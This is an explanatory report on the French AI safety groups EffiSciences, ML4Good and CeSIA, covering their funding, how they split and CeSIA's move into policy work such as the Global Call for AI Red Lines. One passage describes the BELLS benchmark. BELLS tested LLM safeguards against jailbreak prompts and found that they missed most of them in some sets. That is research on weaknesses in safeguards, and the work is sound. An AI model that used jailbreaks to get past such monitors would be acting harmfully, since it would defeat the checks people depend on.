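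The survey cannot show how often attending a programme leads someone to work in the field, because it started with people who had succeeded and left out those who attended a programme and went on to something else. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, some of them through field-building organisations, and that respondents may have thought first of programmes it funded because it was the one asking. The results support funding field-building in general but offer little help in choosing between ML4Good and a university group.

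The scale of the grantmaking may explain why nobody has studied ML4Good more closely. The team had 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its two grants to ML4Good that year came to less than 1 percent of the total.

### Too few posts

EffiSciences had warned of a shortage of internships and jobs, which limited what its graduates could do next. Dana and colleagues wrote that newcomers had to be extremely talented and motivated to overcome it. By June 2023, EffiSciences had taken on one research intern. In its later appeal on Manifund, it said there were few good opportunities to do useful research outside a handful of laboratories.

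*There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that the field as a whole has the same problem. It says that newcomers are normally better off joining an existing organisation than founding one, but that AI safety needed more organisations that could offer full-time jobs.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes two careers that show what a bootcamp can lead to when a next step is readily available. Max Nadeau went to Redwood Research's bootcamp as a teaching assistant, stayed on as an intern and later joined Open Philanthropy. Gabriel Wu attended REMIX, then applied for an internship at Redwood, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. The grantmaker picked these examples to make a case, so they are not typical. Redwood was also a laboratory that could take on promising people itself, whereas EffiSciences in 2023 mostly had to send its graduates elsewhere.

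Many applicants still seem to have trouble finding jobs in AI safety. In a short 2026 post on the EA Forum's *AI safety* page, a coach who had advised more than 70 people trying to move into the field called talk of a desperate talent shortage "deeply misleading". Many of those people had been rejected repeatedly. Grantmakers still see unfilled needs, particularly for founders and experienced generalists. Both the coach and the grantmakers can be right if the people applying are not the ones employers are looking for.

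A bootcamp graduate counted as one counterfactual FTE may add less than that to the field. When a graduate wins a post that twenty others wanted, someone else would usually have done the job, so the gain is the difference between the graduate and the next-best candidate, which may be large or close to nothing. Only a graduate who does work that would otherwise have gone undone, for instance by founding an organisation or filling a post that would have stayed empty, adds close to a whole FTE.

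## How CeSIA and ML4Good became separate organisations

In 2024 EffiSciences' work on AI safety passed to two new organisations. The leaders of its AI safety unit founded CeSIA in Paris and turned to policy, public debate and technical research. A dedicated organisation, also called ML4Good, took over the bootcamps. EffiSciences continued with a smaller programme. Open Philanthropy kept funding bootcamps, but CeSIA did not name Open Philanthropy among its main funders.

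### The order of events

In its late 2024 announcement, CeSIA said it was created in March, but in its Manifund appeal it said EffiSciences had established it in May. Perhaps the team formed in March and went public in May. CeSIA was not yet a legal entity in either month, so its donors gave to EffiSciences, and Berthet asked them to leave their names so he could set the money aside.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists help date the legal separation because they name the charity that receives each payment. In its 2024 round, the fund recommended $48,000 for CeSIA and named EffiSciences as the recipient. CeSIA does not appear in the 2025 round. In the 2026 round, the recipient was the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA itself. CeSIA therefore probably registered between mid-2024 and the 2026 round. The exact date is unconfirmed, but a donor could look it up in the official journal where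 French associations announce their creation.

ML4Good seems to have become independent sooner. CeSIA's announcement named Nia Gardner, who had helped organise the first German camp, as ML4Good's executive director and said the new organisation would expand the programme to ten camps a year. Open Philanthropy's January 2025 grant went to ML4Good rather than EffiSciences, so ML4Good could probably accept money in its own name by then. The grant was in pounds, which suggests that ML4Good was legally based in Britain. It later planned twelve camps for 2025 and ten for 2026, in line with the original target.

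The founders gave no detailed reasons for separating CeSIA and ML4Good, but some are easy to guess. By mid-2024 ML4Good's camps had spread well beyond France, while CeSIA wanted to influence France and the European Union. The separation also let funders interested only in training pay for training alone.

The two organisations still shared people. Diego Dorn, the main contributor to CeSIA's first technical project, had been head teacher at some of the camps. Jonathan Claybrough, another ML4Good teacher, joined CeSIA's board and continued to help EffiSciences.

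### From teaching to policy

Ségerie, previously head of AI at EffiSciences, became CeSIA's executive director. Berthet took charge of operations while still director of EffiSciences. Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on Redwood Research's REMIX programme, led research, and Manuel Bimich led strategy. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was part-time scientific director. By late 2024 CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers, compared with four employees in all of EffiSciences in June 2023.

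CeSIA justified the change of direction by arguing that technical research alone could not make AI safe. It thought even a good technical solution would achieve little if policymakers and the public did not understand the problem. France seemed a useful place to work on this because it was due to host an international AI summit in February 2025, had expressed strong reservations about the EU's AI Act during negotiations, and favoured releasing AI models openly, which CeSIA feared would make misuse harder to control.

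Most of CeSIA's policy work in 2024 was bringing people together and contributing expertise. It held round tables with the AI company Mistral, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and French regulators. It also helped draft the code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. CeSIA reported that the summit organisers' expert consultation cited its contribution 11 times. The citations are a sign that people read its work, but they do not show that it changed policy.

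CeSIA's public outreach had a far larger audience than EffiSciences' courses. CeSIA advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos had more than three million views in a month. CeSIA estimated that this video reached almost a tenth of French YouTube users. The estimate counts every view as a different person living in France, so the true share must be lower.

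The main technical project was BELLS, the Benchmark for the Evaluation of LLM Safeguards. Companies often add a safeguard to a language model, a second system that monitors what users ask and what the model answers. BELLS tests the safeguard instead of the model. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Every safeguard detected fewer than 34.2 percent of the jailbreaks in at least one set. Safeguards also tended to fail in situations that their developers had not anticipated during training.

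CeSIA wanted research to supply "new narratives" for its conversations about AI risk, and the one it drew from BELLS was that safeguards were "full of holes". Concrete failures are more useful to a policymaker than abstract warnings. But an organisation that chooses experiments partly for their message has less reason to look for cases where safeguards work, so it would be worth having other researchers repeat the tests. CeSIA also did what it called very exploratory work on whether people could build advanced AI as ordinary, readable code, which might be safer than a neural network whose workings nobody fully understands.

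CeSIA kept the university teaching. It continued the accredited course at ENS and ENS Paris-Saclay, put recordings online, held about one small event a week, and developed the course into a textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. On Manifund the team reported that it had taught or spoken to more than 1,000 students, up from 700 a year earlier. But it put the number of people it had steered towards AI safety careers at "more than 30", almost the same as before. Either few of the additional students had moved towards such careers or the team had not updated its count.

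### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on CeSIA's Manifund page that advocacy, research and field-building seemed very different things for such a small, new organisation to attempt at once. He asked how worried the team was about spreading itself too thin.

Berthet agreed that CeSIA might eventually have to narrow its work. He thought that trying several approaches for now would show which had the most effect and which CeSIA could drop. All three seemed important to him for making France more safety-conscious, and CeSIA had more than 15 dedicated volunteers to help. He also argued that the activities supported one another, because teaching brought in volunteers and technical work gave CeSIA a reason to talk to public institutions that wanted its tools.

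His answer was strongest on teaching, which the team had done for two years and knew how to staff. BELLS needed only a few technical people, and CeSIA could limit it to a few benchmarks if money ran short. His answer was weaker on advocacy, since CeSIA had not yet begun policy advocacy as such and was still recruiting someone to do it. Its public awareness work relied on one employee at about half time and three or four volunteers.

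Advocacy has nevertheless become the most visible part of CeSIA's work. *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, a CeSIA newsletter about the European Commission's plans to loosen its AI rules, described the organisation as a non-profit devoted to training, research and public information. By early 2026, CeSIA described itself in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* as an independent think tank that also analysed policy and made strategic recommendations. The three jobs it advertised that May were in communications, policy analysis and operations. CeSIA's news about its own work in its May and July newsletters covered polls, letters and treaties but no new benchmark, although newsletters for a general audience may leave out technical work.

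Nanda's concern therefore seems to have been reasonable. CeSIA dealt with it partly as Berthet had suggested, by putting more effort into one activity, and handing over the bootcamps must also have helped.

### Red lines and the work of 2025 and 2026

CeSIA's best-known project is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that asked governments to agree on things no AI system should be allowed to do. Ségerie started and co-led the campaign. According to the announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, CeSIA initiated it with The Future Society, a policy non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley.

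The organisers released the letter on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, reported more than 200 prominent signatories in *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines later counted more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations. According to *AI Red Lines*, a follow-up research agenda, the campaign's backers presented the letter to the UN Security Council.

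This was a remarkable achievement for an organisation that had grown out of a student group less than two years earlier, though its partners share the credit. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), set a harder goal, calling on governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. In July 2026, CeSIA was still helping to work out what such an agreement might contain. It worked on the red lines section of a model treaty from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Its proposals included bans on autonomous cyberweapons, on AI help in developing weapons of mass destruction and on systems that escape human control.

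That month's newsletter, CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, also described an open letter to the president of the European Commission. CeSIA sent it on 9 July with six other European organisations and supporters including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories urged the Commission to use the power it was due to gain on 2 August to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. CeSIA had also analysed 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on governing AI and found that 73 percent raised safety. Participation was voluntary, so the figure describes those already engaged in the debate, not world opinion.

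CeSIA also commissioned a poll of French public opinion from OpinionWay and published the results in May 2026 in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*. Only 8 percent of respondents wanted AI development in France and Europe to speed up, while 42 percent wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. When asked what should guide AI, 62 percent chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21 percent chose performance and innovation. Advocacy groups often commission polls to support a position they already hold, and the wording of these two options may have favoured the first, but the gap is large enough that different wording might not reverse it.

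In the same month, CeSIA began advising on how others should fund research. It and the Paris Peace Forum, which organises an annual conference on global problems, sent a questionnaire to governments and foundations that support work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Their *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026) asked how quickly funders could make grants, where their work overlapped and whether they would run joint calls for proposals. The organisers intended the answers to inform talks among the G7's digital ministries, as France held the group's presidency that year.

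### CeSIA's money

In its 2024 appeal on Manifund, CeSIA planned to spend $338,000 over 12 months.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salaries for six full-time equivalents | $212,000 |
| Research grants and internships | $50,000 |
| Talks, round tables and workshops | $24,000 |
| Offices, equipment, travel and computing | $52,000 |
| Total | $338,000 |

The salaries average about $35,000 per full-time equivalent, which is modest for experienced staff in Paris. The budget had no separate line for bootcamps. CeSIA had already raised $150,000, enough for its heads of research and policy and half the executive director's post, and needed another $188,000. The appeal probably failed. Nathan Metzger wanted to donate through it but could not, and he complained about its high minimum and short deadline. The $48,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year would have covered about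 a quarter of the gap.

By the end of 2024 CeSIA had other support. It thanked the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Longview Philanthropy and a new Swedish foundation that it did not name. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, paid for most of the textbook through Manifund. CeSIA did not say how much each gave. It also left out its smaller donors, so Open Philanthropy could still have made a small grant.

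Open Philanthropy's known contribution was indirect. Its $205,000 grant of July 2023 helped support EffiSciences while CeSIA's future founders worked there. EffiSciences had expected its funds to last until the end of April 2024, about when CeSIA began. The grant may therefore have kept the team together long enough to start a new organisation, but it probably paid for little of CeSIA's own work. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for the red lines campaign only if the team would otherwise have broken up or found no other backer.

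After the campaign's launch, CeSIA tried to raise more money through *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, an appeal on Manifund that closed on 3 January 2026. CeSIA asked for at least $150,000, and ideally $400,000, to turn the signatures into international agreements. The larger sum exceeded its planned budget for all of 2024. The appeal had raised nothing with nine days left. The famous signatories had evidently not made the work easy to fund, at least on Manifund, which is better suited to smaller gifts.

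The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was more generous. The fund recommended $145,000 for CeSIA and pledged another $53,000 on condition that CeSIA raise money elsewhere. The whole amount came from Jaan Tallinn. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main donors, contributed alongside Tallinn to most of the organisations in that round, but not to CeSIA. Well-established groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI also received money from Tallinn alone, so this need not mean that Moskovitz thought poorly of CeSIA.

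### EffiSciences and its founders after the split

After its AI work split off, EffiSciences used the bootcamp format for biosecurity. It planned a five-day residential camp, probably for 2025, led by two postdoctoral virologists, Erwan Sallard and Sriram Kumar. Participants would learn how dangerous outbreaks begin and spread, then work in groups on problems such as modelling an epidemic or recognising hazardous genetic sequences.

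The camp had very little money. EffiSciences had applied to Erasmus+ without success and could commit only €5,000 of its own, enough for lodging, food and insurance. It asked for another $5,500 on Manifund and received $1,300. By its own estimates, that would help some participants with travel but leave nothing to pay the teachers, organisers or cooks. EffiSciences has not posted any results from the camp on Manifund.

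To reassure donors, EffiSciences pointed to ML4Good's record. Participants rated their understanding at 2.76 before a camp and 3.47 after it, on a scale that EffiSciences did not specify, and their average score for recommending the camp was 9 out of 10. These ratings are weak evidence of any effect on participants' careers. EffiSciences added that Open Philanthropy had found ML4Good cost-effective enough to increase its funding for 2025. If so, Open Philanthropy had assessed the programme in some way before making the larger grant.

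Other founders of EffiSciences also moved into AI policy. Siméon Campos went to SaferAI, which works on how companies manage the risks of AI, and became an adviser to CeSIA. The Survival and Flourishing Fund first recommended money for SaferAI in late 2022, well before CeSIA existed. Up to 2025, it recommended $509,000 for SaferAI, plus $111,000 in matching funds, more than twice what it recommended for CeSIA. Andréoletti became head of research at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a French organisation that works on AI security.
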